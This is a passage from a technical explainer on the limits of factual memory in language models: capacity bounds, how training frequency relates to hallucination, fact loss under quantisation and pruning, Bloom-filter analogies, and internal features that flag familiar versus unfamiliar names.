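With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. At 2 bits per fact, the inequality holds with equality when D is about 0.193, because 3.32 − 0.71 − 0.61 = 2.00. The memory must therefore get about 19% of the facts it has seen wrong, however it stores them. If it has seen only half of the possible facts, it has to guess the rest, and those guesses are wrong 90% of the time. The overall error rate is then at least 0.5 × 19.3% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 55%.

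A memory could reach the 19% floor only by blurring all the facts together. It could instead keep some facts whole and drop the rest. With 2 bits available per fact and 3.32 needed, it could keep 60% of the facts exactly and guess on the other 40%, but its error rate would be about 36%, nearly twice the floor. The following figures, which Wang and colleagues calculated for 5,000 possible questions, ten answers and a memory of 160 bits, show that blurring has the same advantage on a larger scale. The memory has room for 48 exact facts.

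| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts, all blurred | Overall error, all blurred | Overall error, up to 48 kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% | 89.1% |

As the learner sees more facts, the blurred memory becomes much less reliable about each one, even though its overall score improves.

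Errors are easier to avoid in a memory that keeps facts whole, because they all fall on the 40% of facts it dropped. A signal that separated these from the rest would let it answer 60% of the questions perfectly and abstain on the others. In an ideally blurred memory, every answer has the same 81% chance of being right, so it could justify no more than 81% confidence in any of them. Reporting 81% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Asking which facts survived therefore assumes that the weights behave at least partly like the first kind of memory. Wang and colleagues also give the learner the list of questions it has seen without counting it against storage. If the learner had to store that list, it would have less room for the answers.

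In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) studied a single d × d matrix that has to match each of p input vectors with its own target among p candidates. For large d, a matrix can match them all only if p ln p is less than d²/2. With d = 1,000, and so a million weights, the limit is about 46,500 pairs, although the smaller matrices in their tests held somewhat more than the formula predicts. Beyond the limit, a substantial share of the pairs fail together, because they all use the same weights. The best solution raises each correct target's score only just above the highest competing score, so a fact could be fully stored and still be easy to dislodge.

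### Overloading a language model

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions by teaching language models random facts. They invented names, gave each one a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on two sentences about each name. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. The table shows the error rate when they later asked the model for the digits. Guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

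| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Training on more facts led to more errors, but with larger adapters the rise began at a higher number of facts. Three other models, including Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern at rank 16. On names that did not appear in training, the error rate stayed near 90%, as the bound predicts.

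The adapters probably weren't full, though. Even the smallest has about three million weights, going by the published dimensions of Qwen3 8B. The 28,672 digits contain only 95,000 bits, or about 0.03 bits per weight, far below any of the measured capacities. Each fact also appeared only about 20 times in training, compared with 1,000 times in the experiments that reached 2 bits per weight. Too little repetition and interference between facts are therefore more likely causes of the errors than a lack of room. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a stand-in for memory size and don't equate it with B.

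The averages also don't show which kind of memory the adapters formed. An error rate of 38.2% would result if the model had kept 58% of the digits and guessed the rest, but also if it had kept only partial information about every digit. Rewording the questions provides a little more information. In a DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights that had learned 2,048 facts, the error rate was 5.2% on direct questions, 19.6% on paraphrases and 23.8% on questions that described the relation differently. The model had therefore stored some of those facts only partly, in a form it could recall from certain wordings but not others.

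Facts take up less storage when they follow from one another. The error rate on 8,192 questions was 9.1% when the answers were derived from 820 underlying facts, and 44.7% when every answer was independent. But the rules that connect facts need storage too. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the information a model holds about its training data is the sum of three parts: the rules, the facts that the rules don't explain, and a record of which examples were in the training set. When a model's storage is fixed, using more of it for one part leaves less for the others.

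They tested this with small models trained on 24,704 basic facts about invented entities. They kept the number of training examples constant and varied the number of rules for combining facts from 16 to 6,400. They then counted the false statements that each model scored at least as high as its lowest-scoring true statement. With 6,400 rules, models of a given size generally accepted more false statements, though larger models accepted fewer. A model that has become better at reasoning from general patterns may therefore have had to give up some arbitrary facts.

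### How often the training text states a fact

How often a fact appears in the training text was the earliest well-documented guide to whether a model lacks it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on facts with little support in the training text.

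Few developers release their training data, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) couldn't count how often each subject appears in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses Wikipedia page views as a substitute. Its test, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

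PopQA remains hard for newer models of modest size. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) report accuracies in *PretrainRL* of 13.1% for Qwen3 4B, 16.3% for Qwen3 8B and 23.7% for Llama 3 8B. When they searched more widely through each model's most likely answers, they found the correct one about twice as often, for 31.6%, 37.1% and 48.7% of questions. Evidently, many of the facts the models got wrong had left a trace in the weights that was too weak to outrank a wrong answer.

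Their explanation is that common facts crowd out rare ones. Suppose the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in the training text 1,000 times as often as the statement that brand B's are blue. A model can reduce its loss considerably by learning that all shoes are red, but it then confidently gives the wrong colour for brand B. The researchers therefore trained the models to lower the probability of popular wrong answers and raise the probability of right ones. Accuracy on PopQA rose to 48.6% in Qwen3 8B, compared with 38.5% after ordinary further training. Because the training supplied correct answers, the gain doesn't show how much the models had already stored, but the ten-point difference suggests that wrong answers with high probability were part of the problem.

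If rare facts are more often wrong, counting how often the relevant words appear in the training data might help warn a user about a particular answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a family of models whose training data is public. They built an index of 1.3 trillion tokens to count how often any short sequence occurs. For each question and answer, they looked up sequences of one to five tokens and key phrases such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". They compared these counts with the average log-probability the model gave the words of its own answer.

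The model's own probabilities were the better guide. On two sets of questions that the model had to answer from memory, counts for the question had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Combining counts with probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree that had to separate right answers from wrong ones was correct 77.3% of the time with the answer's probability alone and 78.1% with further features, including the counts. (Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50%.)

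The improvement was larger on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, where the same kind of tree went from 58.8% to 72.7%. But a plain cut-off on the probability already reached 64.2%, and results on this set varied widely between runs. Some of the gain also had little to do with facts. The counts helped the tree isolate 57 wrong outputs, and in the examples the researchers give from this group, the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

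Counting exact word sequences is a crude way to measure whether a fact was in the training text. It misses every paraphrase, and 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never occurred in the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues used a better measure, which requires the subject and the answer to appear in the same document. But this method needs the right answer in advance, so it can explain errors but can't be used to warn of them.

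### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) links frequency to error by an argument that doesn't depend on memory size. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and each of 200 is the only one about that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't include that person's birthday. About 20% of new birthday statements should therefore concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training set. This is the Good–Turing estimate of what a sample has missed.

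Now suppose that a model generates birthday statements and is calibrated in the sense that it produces each class of statements about as often as they occur in reality. It must then produce birthdays that it has never seen about 20% of the time. It has no way of knowing which dates are right, and for each person there are hundreds of wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In simplified form, the bound is

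hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − a small correction.

The correction shrinks as the training set grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. The result applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

The bound uses the seen-once facts only to estimate how many others the training text left out. It does not mean that models get the seen-once facts wrong, and it would hold even for a model with unlimited memory that stored all of them. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, the bound concerns missing coverage. A real model probably also fails to store many of the facts that appeared only once, which would add further errors.

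The bound applies to models that are calibrated in the sense that they keep generating facts in the proportions of their training data. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, and Xu and colleagues point out that a scorer which gives every true claim a probability of 1 and every false claim a probability of 0 is perfectly calibrated in that usual sense and makes no errors. A model that abstains on unfamiliar people no longer generates facts in the proportions of its training data, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that recognises its gaps.

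### Training on fewer facts

If a model will lose some facts, developers can try to choose which ones. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) measured how much information models hold about facts and related it to the models' accuracy. They found that removing part of the training data can help a model of limited capacity memorise more facts.

This differs from the idealised calculation, in which the best strategy is to spread storage over everything, because that calculation assumes a perfect code and answers that are all equally worth storing. In actual training, text that a model can't retain still affects the weights, as the experiment with junk text showed, and each repetition of one fact takes the place of a repetition of another.

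Removing data would also make it easier for the developer to tell which facts the model kept. The model can't have stored a fact that appears nowhere in the remaining text, although it may still infer that fact. It can also fail to store facts that do appear there, so the developer can only list the facts it might have kept. Removing data doesn't give the model itself any record of what it missed.

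### Removing detail from trained weights

Developers also compress models after training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights or sets them to zero. Researchers can ask a model the same questions before and after compression, which is a more direct test of which facts are lost first.

Allen-Zhu and Li quantised models that had stored as many facts as they could. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 had a negligible effect, but going to 4 reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to 0.7. Ordinary models seem to tolerate quantisation better. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Factual recall generally fell, and more so in the smaller models of a family, but the losses were never severe and recall occasionally improved. One plausible reason is that ordinary models store fewer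 facts than they could, which leaves spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Different quantisation methods may also have contributed.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on which facts are most fragile. The researchers tested four models and, for each one, rated every question by how many of the other three could answer it at full precision. In every setting, questions that all three could answer were the least likely to be lost, and questions that fewer could answer were lost far more often. Random noise affected the same kinds of questions, so fragility seems to depend on the fact rather than the rounding method. This fits the idea that a fragile fact is one whose correct answer only narrowly beats competing answers.

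However, that experiment rounded activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, not its weights. A fact that seems lost may therefore still be in the weights, even if the model can no longer retrieve it. Pruning results are similarly ambiguous. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), many answers that the original model could produce became "recognition-only" after pruning, meaning the model could still choose them from a list but not generate them. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too. Recognition alone doesn't prove that a fact survived intact, because a list of options helps the model, as it did with the reverse questions in WikiProfile. But a model that fails to generate an answer after compression may still recognise it, so the failure is poor evidence that the fact is gone.

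Losing facts may not make a model much less confident, since perplexity, the usual measure of damage, hardly rises. Perplexity is the average loss on a text, converted into an effective number of equally likely next words, so lower is better. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes results from LLM-KICK, a set of tests for compressed models. Every pruning method caused significant losses on knowledge questions after removing only 25% to 30% of the weights, while perplexity rose very little. Models whose weights were removed in a fixed pattern lost more than 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions but still had reasonable perplexity.

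Compression can make a model much worse at recalling rare facts while barely changing its perplexity, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all words. Suppose that one word in a hundred depends on a rare fact, and that compression lowers the probability the model gives each of these words from 1/2 to 1/16 but doesn't affect the others. The loss on these words rises by three bits, but the average loss rises by only 0.03 bits, which increases perplexity by about 2%.

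Perplexity also measures only the probability of the correct text. When the correct answer loses probability, that probability may spread over many alternatives, which would lower the model's confidence, or it may move to a single wrong answer, which the model would then give as confidently as before. Accuracy and perplexity together can't distinguish these outcomes. Researchers would have to compare the model's confidence in its answers before and after compression, separately for the facts it lost and those it kept.

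### Where frequency misleads

Across thousands of questions, frequency predicts errors well. Rare facts are repeated less often in training, are displaced by more common answers, and are the first to be lost when a model's precision is reduced. In the strongest models, they are also harder to recall even when the weights contain them. Counts predict errors on a single answer much less reliably, partly because researchers usually count something other than mentions of the fact itself. Page views, for example, measure interest in a subject, so they are the same for a question about where Barack Obama was born and one about a street he lived on as a child, although the training text must mention his birthplace far more often.

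Popularity can even cause errors, as when the association between Obama and Chicago leads a model to give the wrong birthplace. Zhang and colleagues found that answers more common in the training text were more likely to be right, but only up to a point. The most common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or formulaic phrases. A warning based on rarity would not flag these errors.

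## Whether a lossy memory can mark its own gaps

A memory that keeps some facts whole and drops the rest can have a signal that flags the dropped ones, unlike a memory that blurs every fact equally. Which kind a language model forms depends partly on space, because a record of what the weights contain also takes up room in the weights. Since 1970, computer scientists have been able to keep such a record in very little space, provided that it may sometimes wrongly report that an item is stored. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that language models face the same trade-off between space and errors. On their account, a model that makes confident errors about arbitrary facts may be using its limited memory as well as it can.

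### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. A small one might have ten bits, numbered 0 to 9 and all starting at 0, and two hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any text into a position in the row. To store "Ana's birthday is 3 March", a program computes the two positions for that text, say 1 and 4, and changes both bits to 1. "Ben's birthday is 9 June" gives positions 4 and 7. Bit 4 is already 1, so only bit 7 changes. To check a claim later, the program computes the claim's two positions and accepts it if both bits are 1.

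| Claim | Positions | Bits | Filter's answer | Stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 3 March | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| Ana, 4 March | 2 and 7 | 0, 1 | no | no |
| Ben, 1 May | 1 and 7 | 1, 1 | yes | no |

If either of a claim's two bits is 0, the program never stored the claim, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. But both bits can be 1 even for a claim the program never stored, since other claims may have set them. The filter therefore accepts every stored claim along with some others, and the bits don't show which are which. With three of the ten bits at 1, a random new claim has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of passing, and that chance rises as the program stores more.

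In return, the filter needs fewer than 10 bits per item to accept only 1% of false claims, however long the items are. Any test that accepts all the stored items needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per item, where q is the share of false claims it accepts. For 1%, that minimum is 6.6 bits.

This minimum comes from a counting argument. Each state of the memory accepts some share q of all plausible claims. If the n true claims fall at random among the plausible ones, the chance that a given state accepts all n is about qⁿ. The memory therefore needs at least 1/qⁿ states so that every possible set of true claims has a state that accepts it. Representing that many states takes n log₂(1/q) bits, so halving the share of wrong acceptances always requires one more bit per fact.

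### From filters to language models

Guo and Li treat a language model as a membership test, which decides whether a claim belongs to the set of stored facts. Given any plausible claim, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be true. Their argument has four premises:

- Truth is arbitrary. The true claims are a random subset of the plausible ones, so nothing about a claim reveals whether it is true.
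- Truth is sparse. Plausible claims vastly outnumber true ones.
- Memory is limited. The weights hold only a certain number of bits per fact about which claims are true.
- The log-loss measures how good the scores are. A score s costs −ln s if the claim is true and −ln(1 − s) if it is false, so confident errors are very expensive.

The setting otherwise favours the model. Its training data contains every true claim and no errors, and any claim outside the data counts as false. The training text therefore has none of the gaps that Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on.

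The main theorem compares the distribution of scores on facts, P, with the distribution of scores on non-facts, Q. The memory per fact must be at least

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log₂[P(s) / Q(s)],

where the sum runs over the possible scores. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the scores separate facts from non-facts. For a filter that accepts every fact and a share q of the non-facts, the sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/q), which is the minimum from the counting argument. The theorem holds in the limit where facts become a vanishing share of all plausible claims. In that limit Guo and Li also construct a filter that reaches the minimum, although it would be too slow to use in practice.

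They then find that only one way of assigning scores achieves a given log-loss with the least memory. It gives the same high score, s\*, to every fact and to a share q\* of the non-facts, and 0 to all the other non-facts. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q\*).

Part of the reason is that if the model gave some score only to non-facts, it could replace that score with 0 and reduce its loss without using any more memory. A non-fact must therefore either score 0 or share its score with facts. The full proof shows that one shared score is better than several. It also rules out forgetting some facts outright and giving every claim a middling score.

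### Birthdays at three bits each

If a model has 3 bits of memory for each person's birthday, q\* is 2⁻³, or 1/8. Of the 364 wrong dates for a person, about 45 get the same score as the right one, and the rest get 0.

No cut-off separates the right date from the 45 wrong ones, because a cut-off below s\* accepts all 46 and one above it rejects them all. Counting how many of the year's dates reach s\* doesn't show whether the model has stored a person either. For a person it has never stored, the test treats all 365 dates as wrong, and an eighth of them, about 46, reach s\* by chance. That count varies by about six from person to person, which hides the one extra date that a stored person has. Accepting the right date is also much weaker than recalling it, since a model that had to pick one of the 46 would be right about 2% of the time.

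The memory determines how many non-facts share the score, while the height of the score depends on how much weight facts carry compared with non-facts. If the two kinds carry equal weight in total, the best shared score at 3 bits is 8/9, or 89%. If each of the 365 dates carries equal weight, it is about 2%, which is too low to be a confident error. The argument therefore better explains why right and wrong dates get the same score than why that score is high.

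The calendar is also finite, whereas the theorem describes a limit. Guo and Li give a second formula for a fixed number of plausible claims. The table shows the results of both formulas for a test that accepts every correct date.

| Bits per birthday | Wrong dates accepted, in the limit | Wrong dates accepted, with 365 dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 182 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 45 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
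| 9.95 | 0.4 | 0 |

With 365 dates, perfect marking costs h(p)/p bits per fact, where p = 1/365 and h is the binary entropy from the coverage-compression bound. This comes to 9.95 bits. (Storing the date itself takes only log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits. The membership test costs more because it doesn't assume that each person has exactly one birthday.)

A model with about 10 bits per birthday could accept every right date and reject every wrong one. The memory needed rises by about one bit each time the number of plausible claims per fact doubles. For full birth dates with 67,200 possibilities, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, it is about 17.5 bits. Perfect marking requires infinite memory only in the limit where the number of plausible claims grows without bound. That limit describes open-ended facts, such as the title of an obscure article, better than it describes birthdays.

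### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights, to recognise 15,145 strings of 15 random letters. Every training step used all of these strings and an equal number of fresh random strings labelled as false. As the theory predicts, many false strings got high scores that overlapped those of the true ones. When the researchers gave the true strings more weight in training, the models recognised them more confidently but also accepted more false ones. With little weight on the true strings, however, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at one or two values. The researchers attribute this to the architecture and the function that turns the model's output into a score.

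To measure the fit, they calculated the divergence between the scores of true and false strings. It was about 12% higher than the smallest divergence that could achieve the same losses. They also varied how common the true strings were. The excess was 12% to 20% when true strings made up 0.3% or 3% of all possible strings, and 40% to 45% when they made up 30%.

A second set of tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion weights. The researchers trained small LoRA adapters on it to recognise 10,000 items, either random 13-digit IDs or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. In one ISBN run it was 3.4 bits per fact, close to the figure in the birthday example.

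These results support the predicted pattern of scores more than the claim about memory. The measured divergence and the minimum come from the same scores, so a small difference between them doesn't show how many bits the weights hold. The training was also designed to match the theory, because the models learned from labelled false claims under the log-loss. In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict the next word, and few of the claims it reads are labelled as false.

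### Accepting fewer facts to reject more errors

A cautious system can give up some facts in order to reject more errors. Xu and colleagues calculate the best it can do when its scores carry R bits of information per fact. If it accepts a share α of the facts, the share β of non-facts that it accepts must satisfy, in the limit of sparse facts,

β ≥ 2^(−[R + h(α)] / α).

With R = 3 and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound gives these figures:

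| Right dates accepted | Lowest share of wrong dates accepted | Wrong dates per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 45.5 |
| 90% | 6.9% | 25 |
| 75% | 3.0% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.4 |

So giving up half of the birthdays could remove nearly all the errors. But a model that has given every right date the same score as 45 wrong ones can't reach the lower rows by raising its threshold; it would have to store the birthdays differently.

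In the limit, β never reaches zero while the system accepts a fixed share of the facts, but it does with a real calendar. By Guo and Li's formula for a fixed number of claims, 3 bits per birthday would be enough for a memory to keep about a third of the right dates and accept no wrong ones, so it would mark all of its gaps.

Training doesn't necessarily discourage a memory of this kind. The shared score does best when facts are weighted far out of proportion to their number, as in the experiments, where true strings made up half of every batch. If all 365 dates are weighted equally, storing a third of the birthdays exactly gives the same log-loss as narrowing every birthday down to 46 dates.

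Blurring every fact and keeping only some of them exactly also tie on next-word prediction. Guessing evenly among 365 dates gives a loss of 8.5 bits per birthday. With 3 bits of memory per birthday, a model can narrow each one down to about 46 dates, which leaves a loss of 5.5 bits. If a simple rule, such as the first letter of the surname, determines which birthdays it keeps, the model can instead store 35% of them exactly and guess the rest, which leaves 65% of 8.5 bits, again 5.5. Blurring did better in Wang and colleagues' calculation because they counted wrong answers instead of measuring log-loss. The training loss alone therefore doesn't determine which kind of memory a model forms, so the outcome may depend on how training proceeds and how often the text repeats each fact.

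### Facts that follow patterns

Real facts are less arbitrary than random strings. A model can reject the claim that a living novelist was born in 1650 without having stored the novelist's birthday. Engineers have used patterns of this kind to shrink Bloom filters. In a learned Bloom filter, a small neural network first accepts the items that look like members of the set. An ordinary filter then stores the members that the network missed, so the combination still accepts every member.

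*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) tests this design on 1.7 million web addresses of phishing pages. When both filters wrongly accepted 1% of harmless addresses, the ordinary one took up 2.04 megabytes and the learned one 1.31, a saving of 36%. When they were limited to 0.1%, the saving fell to 15%. The saving at the 1% level also depended on the harmless addresses in the test: it was 60% for random addresses and 21% for addresses that people might mistake for phishing pages.

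The learned filter's error rate thus depends on what people ask, unlike that of an ordinary Bloom filter. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) notes that stating a learned filter's performance requires extra assumptions. A learned filter also saves space only if its network is small enough. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) finds that placing ordinary filters both before and after the network works better than placing one only after it.

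The ISBN runs suggest that patterns may help little with the hardest claims. Relative to the theoretical minimum, Qwen3.5-2B did no better on ISBNs than on random IDs, even though pretraining may have taught it something about book numbers. But the false ISBNs began with the first four digits of real ones and ended with a valid check digit, which left few patterns to exploit. A model that knows the patterns can reject implausible claims using little memory, and each halving of the remaining alternatives reduces the memory needed by about one bit per fact. The alternatives that remain are plausible, so they are also the most likely to mislead a reader.

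### How much memory facts receive

The theorem depends on how much information the weights actually hold about a set of facts, not on how much they could hold. A large model does seem to have room for perfect marking. At 2 bits per weight, eight billion weights could hold 16 billion bits, enough to mark more than 900 million full birth dates at 17.5 bits each.

Guo and Li give two reasons why this amount may be far smaller. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation, because models that memorise less tend to do better on new text. Grammar and other widespread patterns also reduce the training loss more than rare facts do, so a model learns them first. In an experiment they cite, a model with about 253 million weights reached only about 40% accuracy on invented people who appeared four times in its training data, and a much smaller model got nearly all of them wrong. Both produced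 fluent but false profiles. Guo and Li's own adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight, compared with about 2 in the transformers they trained from scratch.

Xu and colleagues turn this competition into a bound. Let C be all the information that the weights hold about the training set, C_rule the part that the rules require, and C_gen the part that records which examples the training set happened to include. If a model accepts all n basic facts, then, again in the limit of sparse facts, the share of false alternatives that it accepts is at least

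2^(−[C − C_rule − C_gen] / n).

For example, with 5 bits per birthday, a model could accept as few as 11 wrong dates per person. If rules took up 2 of those bits, the minimum would rise to 45.

The researchers varied the proportion of derived facts in the training data as well as the number of rules. For instance, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a model can derive that Carol is Alice's grandmother. With the basic facts held fixed, small and medium-sized models accepted the fewest false alternatives when derived facts made up a moderate share of the data. Larger models were less sensitive to the mix. This fits the idea that rules and facts compete for memory, but the experiments didn't measure how much information went to each.

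Developers can make a model devote more memory to particular facts by training it further on them, as Guo and Li suggest, but this can damage its existing knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their small model on biographies of new invented people, its knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the earlier biographies back in reduced the final loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

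### One mark for many facts

The minimum of log₂(1/q) bits applies to each fact separately, but facts about the same person or place tend to occur together in text. A single mark for each person could therefore cover many facts and would take far fewer bits than marking each one.

A data structure related to the Bloom filter shows how this could work. It can store a value for each name in a set without storing the names, provided it may return anything for a name outside the set. Recording one of eight sports for each athlete takes little more than 3 bits per athlete, however long the names are. The structure would return a sport for Michael Jordan, who is in the set, and also for Michael Batkin, who is not. Adding a few check bits for each name in the set would catch most such errors. Ten check bits per name would catch all but about one in 1,000 names outside the set.

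Suppose a model stores six facts about each person, as in the invented biographies. A separate mark for each fact that let through one false claim in eight would take 3 bits per fact, or 18 bits per person. A single mark for each person that let through only one unfamiliar name in 1,000 would take 10 bits, or less than 2 bits per fact. The more facts a model stores about each person, the fewer bits the single mark takes per fact.

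The two kinds of mark provide different information. A mark on a name can show that the model has stored something about a person, but not, for example, that it has the person's birthplace and lacks their childhood address. Such a mark would work best if models tended to learn either many facts about a person or none. This reasoning shows only that the mark would fit in the model's memory. Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names are needed to find out whether models form one.

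### Memory outside the weights

A model that can consult documents or a database can also avoid the limit, because the facts no longer need to fit in its weights. *T1* (2025) proves a simple case. The amount a model must memorise to check sums from a memorised table grows with the cube of the range of numbers, but a model that can call a calculator doesn't need to memorise any of the table.

A system that searches only for facts the model doesn't know needs a signal to trigger the search, unlike one that looks up every answer. Errors in that signal lead either to an unnecessary search for a fact the model knows or to a false answer about one it doesn't. The designer can reduce false answers by setting a strict threshold for skipping the search and accepting many unnecessary searches, as long as right and wrong answers don't all get the same score.

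### What a signal could use

The limit applies to any score computed from the weights and the question, including a probe's reading of the hidden states. A probe can't extract more information about the facts than the weights hold, apart from what its own training labels add. But the confidence a model expresses in its output may reflect only part of that information, so a probe could do better than the output, for instance by reading a mark on the name that has little effect on the answer.

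Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues indicate what signs of ignorance remain after ordinary next-word training, in which no claims are labelled as false. During the plateau before it learned about individuals, their small model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

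The model's overconfidence about unfamiliar people began shortly after the plateau. On 16,000 invented people outside the training data, its loss rose above that of an ideal model that knows only how common each birthplace or employer is. Yet the model was less confident about these people than about those in its training data. On average, its top answer had a lower probability, and the remaining probability was more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such errors can be detected to some extent. Gradually enlarging the population made little difference, but they suspect that adding people without enlarging the model would narrow the gap in confidence, because unfamiliar names would become harder to tell from stored ones.

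These averages are consistent with Guo and Li's theory, in which non-facts also score lower on average because most of them score 0. The difficulty is the minority of non-facts that score as high as facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, a lower average could mean that confidence was slightly lower for every unfamiliar person, or that it was much lower for most and no lower for the rest. In the second case, a signal based on confidence would catch most unfamiliar people but miss those about whom the model was most confidently wrong.

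## Signals that a name is familiar

Language models seem to mark which names are familiar, which would take far less memory than marking each fact they know. When a model reads the name of a person, film or city, its hidden states differ depending on whether it can recall anything about the subject. Researchers have found this signal in open models from several developers and in Anthropic's Claude. Strengthening or weakening the signal can make some models decline questions they could have answered, or invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined.

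### Features for known and unknown names

The founding study, *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), tested two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, on 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. The researchers prompted each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

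The rule is rough, as they acknowledge. A model can guess a film's genre, and a model whose weights hold many facts about a player may still miss the attributes tested. The unknown group therefore probably includes some names for which the weights hold facts the model couldn't recall.

The researchers then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name, the point at which a model has read the whole name. They gave each feature a separation score:

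separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

For example, a feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. In each direction, they took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, then chose the feature with the highest such score. This ruled out features that worked for only one type of name. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

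In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 9 of 26. The features that worked best across all four types were also in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Small changes to a name switched which feature was active. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

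A model may have seen a name in training and still get every question about it wrong, so the researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-name feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-name feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The features differ in the expected direction, but they are not exact opposites. At least 41% of the new songs activated neither feature in Gemma 2 2B, so a missing "unknown" signal is weak evidence that a name is familiar to the model. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature was active on more than a fifth of songs that the model was very unlikely to have seen in training. Some of these titles probably match older songs or everyday phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training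 data. For those titles, an active feature would show only that the wording was familiar.

The features might also just track how predictable the end of a name is, since "Jordan" is an easy guess after "Michael". In a large sample of web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the probability the model had given the token. This test is weaker than it looks for the known-name feature, which was active on only 0.6% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08, close to the measured value of 0.067. The correlation for the unknown-name feature was zero, so predictability is a less likely explanation for that feature.

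### Steering a model towards refusals and inventions

The researchers found these features in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. To test whether the features affect what the model does or only separate names, they used the chat version, which Google had trained further to decline some questions it can't answer.

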